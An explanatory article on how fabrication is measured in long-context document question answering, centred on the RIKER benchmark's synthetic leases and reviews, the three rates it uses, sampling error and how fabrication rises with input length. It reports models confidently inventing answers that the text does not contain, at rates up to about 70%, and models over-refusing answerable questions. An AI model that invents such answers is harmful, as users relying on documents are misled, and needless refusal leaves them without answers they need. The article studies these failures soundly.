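# Fabrication in long-context question answering: how it is measured and why it can rise with input length

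## Long inputs, planted facts and what counts as fabrication

In long-context question answering, a language model answers questions about a text that the user supplies, often one as long as a book or a year of company records. Fabrication here means giving a specific answer to a question that the text does not answer. Researchers measure it by asking about things they know are missing from the text and counting how often the model gives a name or a figure anyway. The rates differ widely between models, and in several studies they rise as the text gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With 32,000 tokens of text, the best model fabricated on about 1% of such questions. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that Roig could test fabricated on more than 10%.

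### Tokens, context windows and how documents reach a model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, so 32,000 tokens is about 24,000 words and 200,000 tokens is about 150,000. Other languages have different ratios.

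A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can handle at once, including its reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship of September 2026. The input can fill at most 922,000 of those tokens, or roughly 690,000 English words. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, lists one million tokens for several of its models. It also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, so the size of a window is a poor measure of how well a model uses it.

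A user or a program can put whole documents into the model's context window, or a search step can pick out the passages that look relevant to the question and pass only those to the model. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In some systems the model itself issues the searches.

How the text reaches the model affects which part of the system is responsible for an error. Suppose a tenant's lease is in a company archive and the search step misses it. If the model replies "the text does not give the rent", it is right about the passages it received, and the search is at fault. If the whole archive was in the context window, the same reply is the model's mistake.

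### The planted-fact test

The usual test of long-context recall is the planted-fact test, better known as needle in a haystack. The developer gkamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, put the code online in November 2023; later papers cite him as Kamradt. The procedure, which Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test* describes, is simple:

1. The tester takes filler text, originally essays by the investor Paul Graham, and cuts it to a chosen length.
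2. The tester inserts one out-of-place sentence at a chosen depth, where 0% is the top of the text and 100% the bottom. The original sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco.
3. The model gets the whole text, the question of what the best thing to do in San Francisco is, and an instruction to use only the text.
4. The tester grades the reply and repeats the exercise at other lengths and depths, which gives a grid of scores.

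The slides *LLM Context Length Testing* present the first grids. One covers GPT-4 at 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths. The other covers Claude 2.1 at 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and 35 depths. In long texts, GPT-4 began to miss the planted sentence when it lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1 lost accuracy as the text grew.

Later models have mostly closed those gaps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 retrieved the needle at every position up to one million tokens, though on an internal version of the test. *HISA* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation a model needs to search its context, includes heatmaps that show near-perfect retrieval by DeepSeek-V3.2 from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

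A near-perfect grid is good but fairly narrow evidence that the model can process a text of that length and recover a distinctive sentence from anywhere in it. If the same model later gets a question wrong, it is harder to argue that it could not access the relevant part of the context window.

This kind of test is weaker evidence about ordinary document work. In the original version, the question repeats the wording of the planted sentence, and Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) criticises the test for measuring mostly this kind of word matching. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, adds that the sentence is easier to find because it does not fit the surrounding text. When OpenAI reported its own perfect score, it also acknowledged that few real tasks consist of finding a single, obvious needle.

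A more basic limitation for studying fabrication is that every question in the test has its answer in the text, so a model that never declines to answer loses no marks for it. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) scored recall and fabrication separately. Averaged over lengths up to one million tokens, Gemini-2.5-flash recalled 98.4% of literally stated facts but scored 86.5% on avoiding fabrication, where 100% would mean no fabrication. Deepseek-v3.2-chat scored 99.4% and 86.7% over lengths up to 128,000 tokens. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) did the marking, so the exact figures depend on its reliability, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of about 12 points.

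### Unfaithful, untrue, misread, invented

People use "hallucination" for several different faults, and two distinctions help to sort them.

The first distinction is between faithfulness and factuality. An answer is faithful if the supplied text supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. If a model is given a textbook from 1995 and asked how many planets the solar system has according to the book, "nine" is faithful, although astronomers have since reclassified Pluto. "Eight" matches current astronomy but is unfaithful. Someone who asks what a contract provides wants a faithful answer, and whether the contract contains errors is a separate question.

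If the text concerns well-known people or events, a model may answer correctly from its training without using the text, which also complicates measurement. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili therefore planted invented facts about fictional characters in a long cycle of novels. Roig went further and generated whole collections of documents about nonexistent people and contracts for a test named RIKER.

The second distinction separates unfaithful answers that misread a fact in the text from those that invent a fact the text doesn't contain. For example, a lease might set the rent at $2,400 and have no clause about pets. A model that gives the rent as $2,100, perhaps because the lease next to it has that figure, has misread the lease. If it gives the pet deposit as $500, it has fabricated the answer. Both errors give the user a confident wrong number, but they have different remedies. The model can avoid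 misreading by finding and reading the right passage, but to avoid fabricating it must detect that there is no such passage and abstain, which means replying that the text does not contain the answer.

A fabricated answer can include details from elsewhere in the input. If a model is asked for the pet deposit in a lease that doesn't set one and it answers $500, it may have taken the figure from a neighbouring lease that does. The neighbouring lease is a distractor, a passage that resembles the relevant one but does not answer the question. The reply still counts as fabrication, whatever its cause, because the question had no answer and the model supplied one.

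Testers also have to be sure that an absent fact is absent. Roig can be sure because the documents come from a database that records everything in them. Testers who use natural text have to search it for answers. Before planting its sentences, Chroma retrieved the ten filler passages closest in meaning to each question and had people read them for possible answers. This check is sensible, but it can miss an answer outside the top ten passages, and a model that found that answer would be wrongly marked as fabricating.

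### Tasks close to planted-fact recall

Absent-fact questions are the most similar to the planted-fact test. The tester can ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the text, or about a detail missing from a document that does appear, like the pet deposit above. The second form seems likely to be harder to answer without fabricating, because even after finding the right lease, the model has to notice that it lacks a clause.

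Willison (2025) describes AbsenceBench, a different task with a similar name, in which the model receives a text and a copy with parts removed and has to identify what is missing. Gemini-2.5-flash averaged 71 on it, scoring 95.4 on number sequences but only 30.9 on code changes from GitHub. Unlike an absent-fact question, this task includes the missing material, so the model can find it by comparing the two texts.

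Some tests check whether a model can pick out the right item among many nearly identical ones. OpenAI released one such test, OpenAI-MRCR, with GPT-4.1. It uses long artificial conversations in which the user makes the same request two, four or eight times, such as asking for a poem about tapirs. Similar requests, such as for tapir stories and frog poems, are mixed in. The model then has to reproduce a specific item, such as the third tapir poem. Since that item is always in the conversation, a failure means that the model misread the conversation.

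Counting across documents is harder still. To say how many leases a landlord holds, a model must find every one and add them up. In Roig's 2025 results at 128,000 tokens, the top-ranked model, Qwen3-Next-80B, correctly answered 94.0% of single-document questions but 80.8% of those that drew on several documents. Roig reasonably leaves such questions out of the fabrication figures, since a wrong total can come from a missed document or bad arithmetic rather than invention.

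Naming the source passage is a separate task from answering, and a model can fail at either one alone. It may give the right rent but cite the wrong clause, and a tester who grades only the answer will miss this error. It may also cite a real page for a figure that does not appear there, and a reader who checks only that the page exists will not notice.

### Three rates

A test that can detect both faults needs present-fact questions, which the text answers, and absent-fact questions, which it does not. Three fractions then describe the results:

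- **Grounding accuracy** = present-fact questions answered correctly ÷ all present-fact questions
- **Fabrication rate** = absent-fact questions given a specific answer ÷ all absent-fact questions
- **Over-refusal rate** = present-fact questions met with an abstention ÷ all present-fact questions

A model can answer a present-fact question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain, so the share of wrong answers is 100% minus grounding accuracy and the over-refusal rate. Grounding accuracy alone doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, since both lower it equally. When Chroma placed distractors around a planted fact, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili use "safety tax" for the accuracy a model loses when an instruction not to make things up causes it to over-refuse.

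Scoring needs a rule for separating answers from abstentions, because some replies contain both. "The lease does not mention a pet deposit, though $500 is usual" reports that the fact is absent but also suggests an amount. Roig prescribes the form of the reply and accepts only "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent for absent facts, so a fixed program can do the scoring. When a judge model grades free text, it classifies these mixed replies itself.

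Researchers agree more on the concepts than on what to call them. Roig uses "faithfulness" for a combined score over present-fact and absent-fact questions, whereas Ebrahimzadeh and Salili use it only for avoiding fabrication. Two "faithfulness" percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### How the mix of questions decides a ranking

None of these rates is enough by itself. A model that reads perfectly and always answers has a grounding accuracy of 100%, but its fabrication rate is also 100%. A fabrication rate of zero isn't enough either, because a model can achieve it by abstaining every time, which makes it useless.

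Merging the two sides into one score only hides the problem, because the result depends on how many questions of each kind the tester wrote. Write *p* for the share of present-fact questions, *G* for grounding accuracy and *F* for the fabrication rate. The combined score is then

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*).

Suppose model A correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about facts that are in the input, and fabricates answers to 40 of 100 questions about facts that are not. Model B correctly answers 90 of the first set and fabricates answers to 5 of the second.

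| Share of present-fact questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| 87.5% | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| 50% | 77.5 | 92.5 |

Model A scores one point higher than the other model when 90% of the questions are about present facts, but 15 points lower when present-fact and absent-fact questions are evenly mixed. Their scores are equal at 87.5%, or seven present-fact questions for every absent-fact one. Neither model changes from row to row.

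Sampling error is a further problem for the first row, where the 90% mix ranks A first because of its five-point lead in grounding accuracy. With 100 questions of each kind, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −2 to +12 points, so it could be due to chance. B's advantage in fabrication rate is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval is about 2% to 11% for B and 31% to 50% for A.

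The right mix depends on the use. A clerk looking up rents in leases that all state a rent will rarely search for an absent fact, but a lawyer checking old contracts for a clause that most of them lack will do so constantly. For the lawyer's work, even an equal mix may overstate model A's performance. The combined score also treats fabricating a clause and missing one as equally serious errors, which many users would dispute.

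A similar case appears in Roig's 2025 results at 32,000 tokens, where Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-Coder-480B tie on the combined score at 86.0%. Qwen3-Next-80B has the higher grounding accuracy, 91.4% against 84.5%, but it fabricated answers to 40.9% of the absent-fact questions, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The combined score gives present-fact questions about five times the weight of absent-fact ones. With equal weights, Qwen3-Next-80B would score roughly 75% and Qwen3-Coder-480B roughly 89%. The size of that gap is doubtful because the test at this length had only about 11 absent-fact questions, each put to the models eight times. Roig suspects that this small number explains Qwen3-Next-80B's unusually high fabrication rate.

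## Questions about people and contracts that do not exist: the RIKER test

Roig developed RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating) at Kamiwaza AI, and the first study tested 33 models. Because the documents come from a database of known facts, fabrication is unusually easy to identify. However, the study's fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens are based on only 11 questions, and some models had very different rates in later runs.

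### From a database to documents

A program fills a database with invented people, companies, properties, dates and amounts. For each lease, the database records the parties, the dates, the rent, and which optional clauses the lease contains and which it lacks. The program then uses templates to turn these records into documents, varying the tone, section order and standard wording. No language model writes the text, because some models, mainly smaller ones, show a bias towards text they generated themselves.

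The documents are commercial leases, field reports by sales agents and staff reviews. The corpus (the whole collection of documents) for the 32,000-token test has 10 leases, 44 field reports and 56 staff reviews. At 200,000 tokens it has 60 leases, 381 field reports and 196 reviews.

These documents draw on shared pools of names. The agent who closed a lease can also be the author of a field report and the subject of a staff review, and a field report about a lease always names that lease's agent. If the program generated each document separately, two reviews from one department might name different managers. Roig calls the consistent version a "Coherent Simulated Universe". This consistency allows questions that span documents, such as which manager wrote the most reviews in a quarter. It probably also makes some absent-fact questions harder, because a model asked for a missing detail about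 a person will find other material about the same person.

### The twelve question levels

The questions come in twelve levels. About half of the questions concern a single document, 40% require several documents, and 10% ask about absent facts. Lewis (2026), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, gives an example of each level:

| Level | What the question needs | Example |
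|---|---|---|
| L01 | A fact stated outright | What is the monthly rent? |
| L02 | A small inference | How long is the lease, given its start and end dates? |
| L03 | A fact from an optional section | What is the pet deposit? |
| L04 | Several conditions at once | Who was the agent on X's lease with Y that began on a given date? |
| L05 | Counting | How many leases does X have? |
| L06 | A sum or average | What is the total monthly rent across all leases? |
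| L07 | A comparison | Does X or Y have more leases? |
| L08 | A complete list | Who are all of X's tenants? |
| L09 | Linked facts from several documents | When does X's most recent lease end? |
| L10 | A period of time | How many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024? |
| L11 | Recognising an entity found nowhere | What is the rent on X's lease with Y, when neither party exists? |
| L12 | Recognising a missing field | What is the early termination fee in X's lease, when the lease sets none? |

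For an L11 question, the program picks names from the same pools as the documents, but only ones that no document uses. These names look as plausible as the real ones, and the right reply is "Unknown". An L12 question concerns a lease that exists, and the right reply is "N/A".

Roig reports a single fabrication rate for L11 and L12 together, so readers can't tell which type of question a model fails. If the questions were split evenly, a model that recognised every unknown name but invented every missing fee would have a 50% fabrication rate, and so would a model with the opposite fault. The first model could be safe for checking whether a company has a contract, but useless for checking what the contract omits.

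The boundary between absent-fact and present-fact questions is also slightly unclear. Roig notes that the answer to the pet-deposit question in L03 may be "N/A". If some L03 questions have that answer, they test abstention but count towards grounding accuracy.

### Scoring without a judge model

A program scores each reply against the database. Replies have a prescribed form, which may be a number alone or a line beginning "Final answer". The program looks for an exact match on names and yes-or-no answers, and it extracts numbers regardless of formatting differences. It ignores the order of lists and accepts known equivalents for some structured replies. The same reply always gets the same score, and a judge model's biases cannot affect it.

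This scoring depends on the model following the required format. Roig defines the fabrication rate as the error rate on L11 and L12, so a garbled reply could count as fabrication even though it invents nothing. The effect is probably small for capable models. Endless output, a common failure, affected under 0.5% of single-document and absent-fact replies for most models. The rate is hard to interpret for the weakest models. Llama-3.2-1B answered only 4.5% of single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, so its 45.5% fabrication rate may reflect general incompetence as much as a tendency to invent.

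The required format might also influence the answer. An instruction to reply with only a number conflicts with replying "Unknown", and some models may supply a number instead.

### What invented documents can and cannot establish

With this design, researchers know for certain which facts are absent from the corpus. They can also use the program to generate a new corpus with new names, dates and amounts, so a model cannot succeed by remembering answers from its training data.

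That protection has limits. Roig acknowledges that a generator with too little variety offers little or no defence against memorisation. New names also leave the form of the test unchanged, so a developer could train a model on old RIKER questions to teach it when to say "Unknown". The model might then score better on a fresh corpus without improving on other documents.

The documents are much tidier than real company files, with no scanning errors or contradictions between sources, and all are in English. Roig therefore claims only that a system that cannot extract known facts from synthetic documents will fail on real ones, not that a system that succeeds on RIKER will succeed elsewhere.

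Even the necessary condition is open to doubt. A corpus with 56 staff reviews built from templates contains many similar passages, and a model that confuses them might do better on more varied documents. A model can also lose marks for a badly formatted answer that a person would understand.

Commercial ties are another reason for caution. The analysis firm Signal65 donated computing for the RIKER studies. Lewis works there and published the later results in partnership with Kamiwaza. In March 2026, Roig noted that nobody had independently replicated the findings with another evaluation framework. A program scores the replies, so anyone with the questions and raw replies could recompute the rates. Roig promised to release both.

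### Eleven questions, each asked eight times

The first study's 32,000-token test had 110 questions, 11 of them about absent facts. Each of those 11 was asked eight times, so each model gave 88 replies to them. Qwen3-Next-80B's fabrication rate of 40.9% is 36 of those 88. Every fabrication rate Roig reports at this length corresponds to a whole number of replies out of 88, which supports the count of 11 questions.

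How far could the 40.9% be from the rate on a much larger set of similar questions? The standard error gives the typical size of the sampling error. For a rate *p* from *n* independent answers, it is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With 88 independent answers, the standard error is √(0.409 × 0.591 ÷ 88) = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 51%. With 11 independent answers, the standard error is about 15 points, and the interval runs from 12% to 70%.

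The larger figure may be closer to the truth, because repeating a question doesn't test the model on a new one. Suppose a model invents a fee for one lease every time and correctly abstains on another every time. Asking about each lease eight times produces 16 replies, but they don't show how the model would handle a third lease. Repeats only reduce the error caused by inconsistent answers to the same question.

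In practice a model may abstain on some repeats and fabricate on others. Let *m* be the number of questions, *k* the number of repeats and *r* the correlation between replies to the same question. The standard error becomes

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ (*m* × *k*)).

The error is 5 points if *r* is 0, when repeats are as good as new questions, and 15 points if *r* is 1, when the replies to a question always agree. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 11 points. Roig ran the models at a temperature of 0.4, which allows some randomness in word choice, so the replies could vary between repeats.

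### A larger run, and a dispute about its length

A separate experiment in the same study gives a better estimate. Roig gave ten models four sets of 300 questions, and half the questions in each set asked about absent facts. Each model again answered every question eight times. Qwen3-Next-80B fabricated on 19.9% of the absent-fact questions, less than half its earlier rate.

Comparing the two figures requires knowing the input length, but the paper gives two different lengths. The description of the experiment says the corpus was 128,000 tokens long, while the table of experiments lists it at 32,000. The number of tokens used is fairly strong evidence for 32,000. Ten models, four sets, 300 questions and eight runs make 96,000 prompts, which together used 2.64 billion input tokens, or about 27,500 each. In the main experiment, prompts averaged about 27,200 tokens in the 32,000-token test and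 98,100 in the 128,000-token test.

The accuracy figures also fit the shorter length. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered 81.4% of the present-fact questions in the larger run, compared with 73.4% at 32,000 tokens and 55.2% at 128,000 in the main experiment. The paper has other inconsistencies of this kind. For example, GLM-4.6's overall accuracy at 200,000 tokens is 26.6% in the discussion but 34.3% in the results table.

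If both rates for Qwen3-Next-80B come from inputs of about 32,000 tokens, chance could explain much of the gap between them. If we cautiously count each of the 11 questions only once, a model with a true fabrication rate of 19.9% would fabricate on four or more of them about 16% of the time, and on five or more about 5% of the time. The observed 36 of 88 replies is equivalent to four and a half of the 11 questions. Qwen3-Next-80B also drew attention because its rate was unusual, and at least one unlucky result is expected among 33 models.

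### How stable are the rates?

In the larger run, the same models answered four different sets of questions about the same documents, so comparing the sets shows how stable each model's fabrication rate is. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate ranged from 18.0% to 21.7% and Qwen3-235B's from 11.2% to 18.5%, while Granite-4-Small's varied by only 0.7 percentage points.

These results also show that repeating questions added some information, though much less than new questions would have. Each set had 150 absent-fact questions, each asked eight times, which produced 1,200 replies per model. Averaged over the ten models, the rates varied between sets about one and a half times as much as they would with 1,200 independent answers, and about half as much as they would with only 150.

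If the original 11 questions follow this pattern, the standard error for Qwen3-Next-80B would be about 8 points. That is probably too low, because the four sets share one corpus and may share a fixed mix of question types. A range of 8 to 15 points seems reasonable, and even at 8 points, the first study's 32,000-token rates are too imprecise to rank models with similar rates.

Roig also tested whether results stay similar when the documents change. The program generated three more 128,000-token corpora with the same settings but different facts, and four models answered questions about them. Overall accuracy across the original and new corpora varied by about 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5, 2.5 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 6.1 points for Granite-4-Small. Roig concludes that RIKER measures a model's ability and that the particular corpus matters little.

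That conclusion is reasonable for overall accuracy, although four models are a small sample. It is much weaker for fabrication, because Roig does not report fabrication rates for the new corpora. Only about a tenth of the questions concern absent facts, so if the fabrication rate rose by 15 points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points. A large change in fabrication could therefore have occurred despite the small differences that Roig observed.

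### Which differences between studies remain unexplained

In March 2026, Roig published a much larger study with new questions, and Lewis followed in June. The table below gives the fabrication rates, in percent, for six of the models at 32,000 tokens. The second column is based on the assumption that the larger run used the shorter corpus. Lewis reports the share of correct replies, so the last column is 100 minus that share.

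| Model | First study, 11 questions | First study, larger run | March 2026 | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.88 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.5 | 17.3 | 6.35 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8 | 18.4 | 12.20 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9 | 19.9 | 7.04 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1 | 15.5 | 20.24 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.8 | 38.8 | 53.04 | 50.7 |

GLM-4.5 and Llama-3.1-70B differ widely in every column, but the difference between Qwen3-Coder-480B and Qwen3-Next-80B is not reliable. Qwen3-Coder-480B looks far safer in the first column, the two are nearly level in the second, and Qwen3-Next-80B has the lower rate in the March results. The 11 questions therefore gave little basis for choosing between them.

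Sampling error is unlikely to explain Qwen3-Next-80B's fall from 19.9% to 7.04%. The March rates at this length are consistent with a test of 126 absent-fact questions, each asked eight times, since 7.04% is 71 of 1,008. Even if each question is again counted only once, and the larger run in the first study had just 150 questions, the size of one set, the difference of about 13 points is roughly three times its standard error.

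Some of the fall may come from the choice of settings. For the March figures in the table, Roig selected the temperature and hardware that gave each model its highest overall accuracy, whereas the first study used a temperature of 0.4 throughout. This choice favours the March results, but its effect on Qwen3-Next-80B's fabrication rate is unclear.

The software that runs the model may also affect the fabrication rate. In the March study, DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated on 14.38% of absent-fact questions on AMD hardware at three temperatures. On Nvidia hardware, its rate ranged from 6.35% to 8.43% at the same temperatures. Roig suspects the difference comes from vLLM, the program that served the models, because the Nvidia machines ran a version about two months newer. If so, a software update roughly halved the measured fabrication rate of an unchanged model. Roig found no comparable difference for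 any other model, so the software version may not explain the result for Qwen3-Next-80B.

The new documents and questions could also have contributed. A general shift to looser scoring or easier questions fits the results less well, because the rates for Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-70B rose between the larger run and March.

Lewis's 6.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B is close to the March figure, but may not be an independent measurement. Lewis's 14.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 matches the unusual March result on AMD hardware to the first decimal place, which suggests that the reports share some data. A more informative check would be to ask Qwen3-Next-80B the first study's questions again, using the March software and settings. If the rate stayed near 20%, the questions and documents would explain the difference. If it fell to about 7%, the software or settings would be the more likely cause.

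## Fabrication at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens: the 172-billion-token study

The March 2026 study used about eight times as many tokens as the first RIKER study and many more absent-fact questions. Fabrication generally rose with input length, but the size of the rise varied greatly. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, most models fabricated slightly more, while seven of 26 fabricated less. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could accept that much text fabricated more than they had at 32,000, and two of them fabricated drastically more.

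### Models, temperatures and runs

Roig tested 35 open-weight models at 32,000 tokens, 26 of them at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000, leaving out any model that did not natively support the longer input. Each model answered every question eight times at each of four temperatures (0.0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0).

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. At temperature 1.0, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and at 0.0 it always takes the most probable one. Settings in between favour more probable tokens more strongly than 1.0 does. If one token has an 80% chance and the only other candidate has 20% at temperature 1.0, the odds are 4 to 1. At 0.4 they become 4^(1 ÷ 0.4), or 32 to 1, which gives the first token a 97% chance.

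The models ran on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, and the differences between platforms were small apart from the DeepSeek-V3.1 anomaly. Even on two identical Nvidia servers at temperature 0.0, Qwen3-235B fabricated answers to 24.0% and 21.6% of the absent-fact questions. A change of two or three points in a single model's rate may therefore be noise.

### The number of absent-fact questions

Roig does not state how many questions concerned absent facts, but the number can be inferred from the percentages. Of the 35 lowest rates reported at 32,000 tokens, 32 fit the 126 questions and eight runs (1,008 replies) inferred earlier. The other three would fit 126 questions with five, six or seven completed runs, and Roig says some runs partly failed. All 26 rates at 128,000 tokens fit 180 questions, and all 11 at 200,000 fit 233. So many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

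At 32,000 tokens, the combined "faithfulness" score is the unweighted average of grounding accuracy and the share of absent-fact questions answered correctly, so the test had equal numbers of grounding and absent-fact questions. The overall accuracy figures imply that absent-fact questions made up about a third of the test, compared with a tenth in the first study, so overall accuracy means something different in the two papers.

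### Rates at the three lengths

The table gives best-case fabrication rates, in percent, for six models. Each figure is the lowest rate for that model and input length across all temperatures and hardware tested.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM-4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
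| GLM-4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |

From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for the other seven. The median change was a rise of 3.8 percentage points. Changes ranged from a fall of 19.0 points for Llama-3.2-1B to a rise of 14.5 for Llama-3.2-3B.

Most of these changes are too small to be convincing individually. If we cautiously count each question once, despite the eight repeats, only three of the 19 rises are more than twice their standard error. The number of models that rose is better evidence, because 19 or more would rise only about one time in 70 if each were equally likely to rise or fall. But that calculation assumes that the models' results are independent, although all the models answered the same questions. The counts are consistent with a single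 set of questions at each length. If so, a slightly harder set at 128,000 tokens would have raised many models' rates together.

The first study gives little evidence that fabrication rises over this range. In its main experiment, 13 models fabricated more at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, and 11 fabricated less. This is a poor comparison, though, because the experiment included only 11 questions about absent facts at 32,000 tokens.

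The evidence is more consistent between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Fabrication rates rose for nine of 11 models in both the March study and the first, though one rise in the first study was only 0.1 percentage points. Ten of the 11 models were in both studies. The first study's percentages are consistent with about 30 absent-fact questions at 128,000 tokens and 55 at 200,000, so chance affects this comparison less.

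For the 11 models in the March study, the mean fabrication rate rose from 23.6% at 32,000 tokens to 26.6% at 128,000 and 39.1% at 200,000. Much of the increase after 128,000 tokens comes from GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7. Without them, the means are 26.3%, 29.8% and 34.8%.

### Is the rise steep?

The paper's abstract describes fabrication as rising "steeply with context length". As evidence, it notes that the best rate nearly triples at 128,000 tokens and that every model exceeds 10% at 200,000. Both statements are accurate, but they make the typical rise look larger than it was.

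The near-tripling is GLM-4.5's rise of two percentage points, from 1.19% (12 of 1,008 replies) to 3.19% (46 of 1,440). A model could reach 12 fabricated replies by fabricating every time on one question and half the time on another, so the ratio depends on very few questions.

The group of models tested at 200,000 tokens was different. Of the seven models with fabrication rates below 10% at 32,000 tokens, five, including GLM-4.5, were not tested at 200,000. Among the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the lowest rate rose from 7.04% to 7.99% and then to 10.25%. That increase is a concern for anyone relying on the answers, but it is much smaller than the increase from 1.19% to 10.25% found by comparing different groups of models.

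For a typical model, the figures do not support Roig's argument that rising fabrication drives much of the loss in overall accuracy. Median overall accuracy fell by 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. If absent-fact questions again made up a third of the test, the median 3.8-point rise in fabrication would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.3 points. Most of the loss must come from questions that the documents do answer, especially those that require counting or adding across documents.

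"Steeply" does fit GLM-4.6, whose fabrication rate reached 69.53%. But its best grounding accuracy also fell, from 94.84% at 32,000 tokens to 57.94% at 200,000, so the model was failing at the whole task. In the first study, Roig tried to fix a similar collapse by raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0. The number of replies that ran on until the software cut them off fell from 184 to four, but overall accuracy also fell, from 37% to 27%, so endless output was not the main cause of the collapse.

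Roig discusses three of the models whose rates fell (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Granite-4-Small) and notes that all three perform poorly in general. A weak model may fabricate less because it abstains more often, including on questions it should answer. This is a guess, since the paper gives no over-refusal rates. It would not obviously explain GLM-4.7, which had a grounding accuracy of about 95% at 32,000 tokens and still improved by almost six points at 128,000.

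### Does choosing the best settings create the trend?

Taking the lowest of several noisy measurements makes a model look better than it is. If a model's true rate is 25% at all four temperatures and each measurement has a typical error of two percentage points, the lowest of the four will average about 23%. Roig acknowledges that most users will see higher rates than the best-case ones because they do not know in advance which temperature suits their model.

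This bias does not seem to explain the rise with length. Roig also reports fabrication at the settings that gave each model its highest overall accuracy, a choice that does not directly favour low fabrication. At those settings, fabrication again rose in 19 models and fell in seven between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all 11 models tested at 200,000 fabricated more there than at 32,000.

Roig made an average of 53 runs per model at 32,000 tokens, 57 at 128,000 and 84 at 200,000. More runs usually mean more combinations of temperature and hardware, and so more chances of getting a low rate by chance. This is another reason the selection would tend to hide a rise at 200,000 tokens.

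Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. GLM-4.5-Air's fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens is 5.75% in one table and 3.37% in another, although both are supposed to show its best-performing temperature and hardware. Roig discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text and produced the tables from the raw data, with human review afterwards. The discrepancies are too small to change the overall pattern, but they are another reason not to rely on differences of one or two percentage points.

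### Good readers that still fabricate

The study's most useful finding may be that models with nearly the same grounding accuracy can have very different fabrication rates. At 32,000 tokens, GLM-4.5-Air answered 91.47% of single-document questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 90.18%, but GLM-4.5-Air fabricated on 3.37% of absent-fact questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 49.50%. The 46-point gap is too large to plausibly be sampling error. These models would probably score similarly on a planted-fact test, so a buyer who relied on one could choose a model that invents answers to about half of the questions it should decline.

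Models with higher grounding accuracy tend to fabricate less. Across the 35 models in the main results table, the correlation between grounding accuracy and fabrication rate is about −0.69, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Roig concludes that grounding and resistance to fabrication are "distinct, weakly correlated properties". They are distinct, but the correlation is too strong to call weak.

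The tendency is much too loose to predict how a particular model will behave. The 21 models in the table with grounding accuracy above 88% have fabrication rates ranging from 1.9% to 53.0%. These are the models people would consider for document work, so their fabrication rates need to be measured separately.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Roig suggests that developers train resistance to fabrication separately, and points out that a model's family predicts it better than its size does. There is some support for this in the Llama 3.1 results, where fabrication does not fall steadily as models get larger. The best-case rate is 40.0% for the model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 49.5% for 70 billion and 26.5% for 405 billion.

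But rates also vary within a model family. GLM-4.5 fabricated on 1.19% of the questions and GLM-4.7 on 16.27%. Models from one developer also have much in common besides their training on when to abstain, such as their data and architecture. A direct test would train copies of one model with and without examples of unanswerable questions and compare their fabrication rates. Without such a test, separate training is a plausible explanation, but the results do not establish it.

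### The "gap" score and its baseline

To show which models fabricate more than their reading ability would predict, Roig calculates a gap:

gap = grounding accuracy + fabrication rate − 100.

GLM-4.5-Air has a gap of 91.47 + 3.37 − 100 = −5.2, and Llama-3.1-70B has a gap of 90.18 + 49.50 − 100 = +39.7. Roig calls models with a gap below +5 "well-calibrated" and those with a gap above +15 "fabrication-prone".

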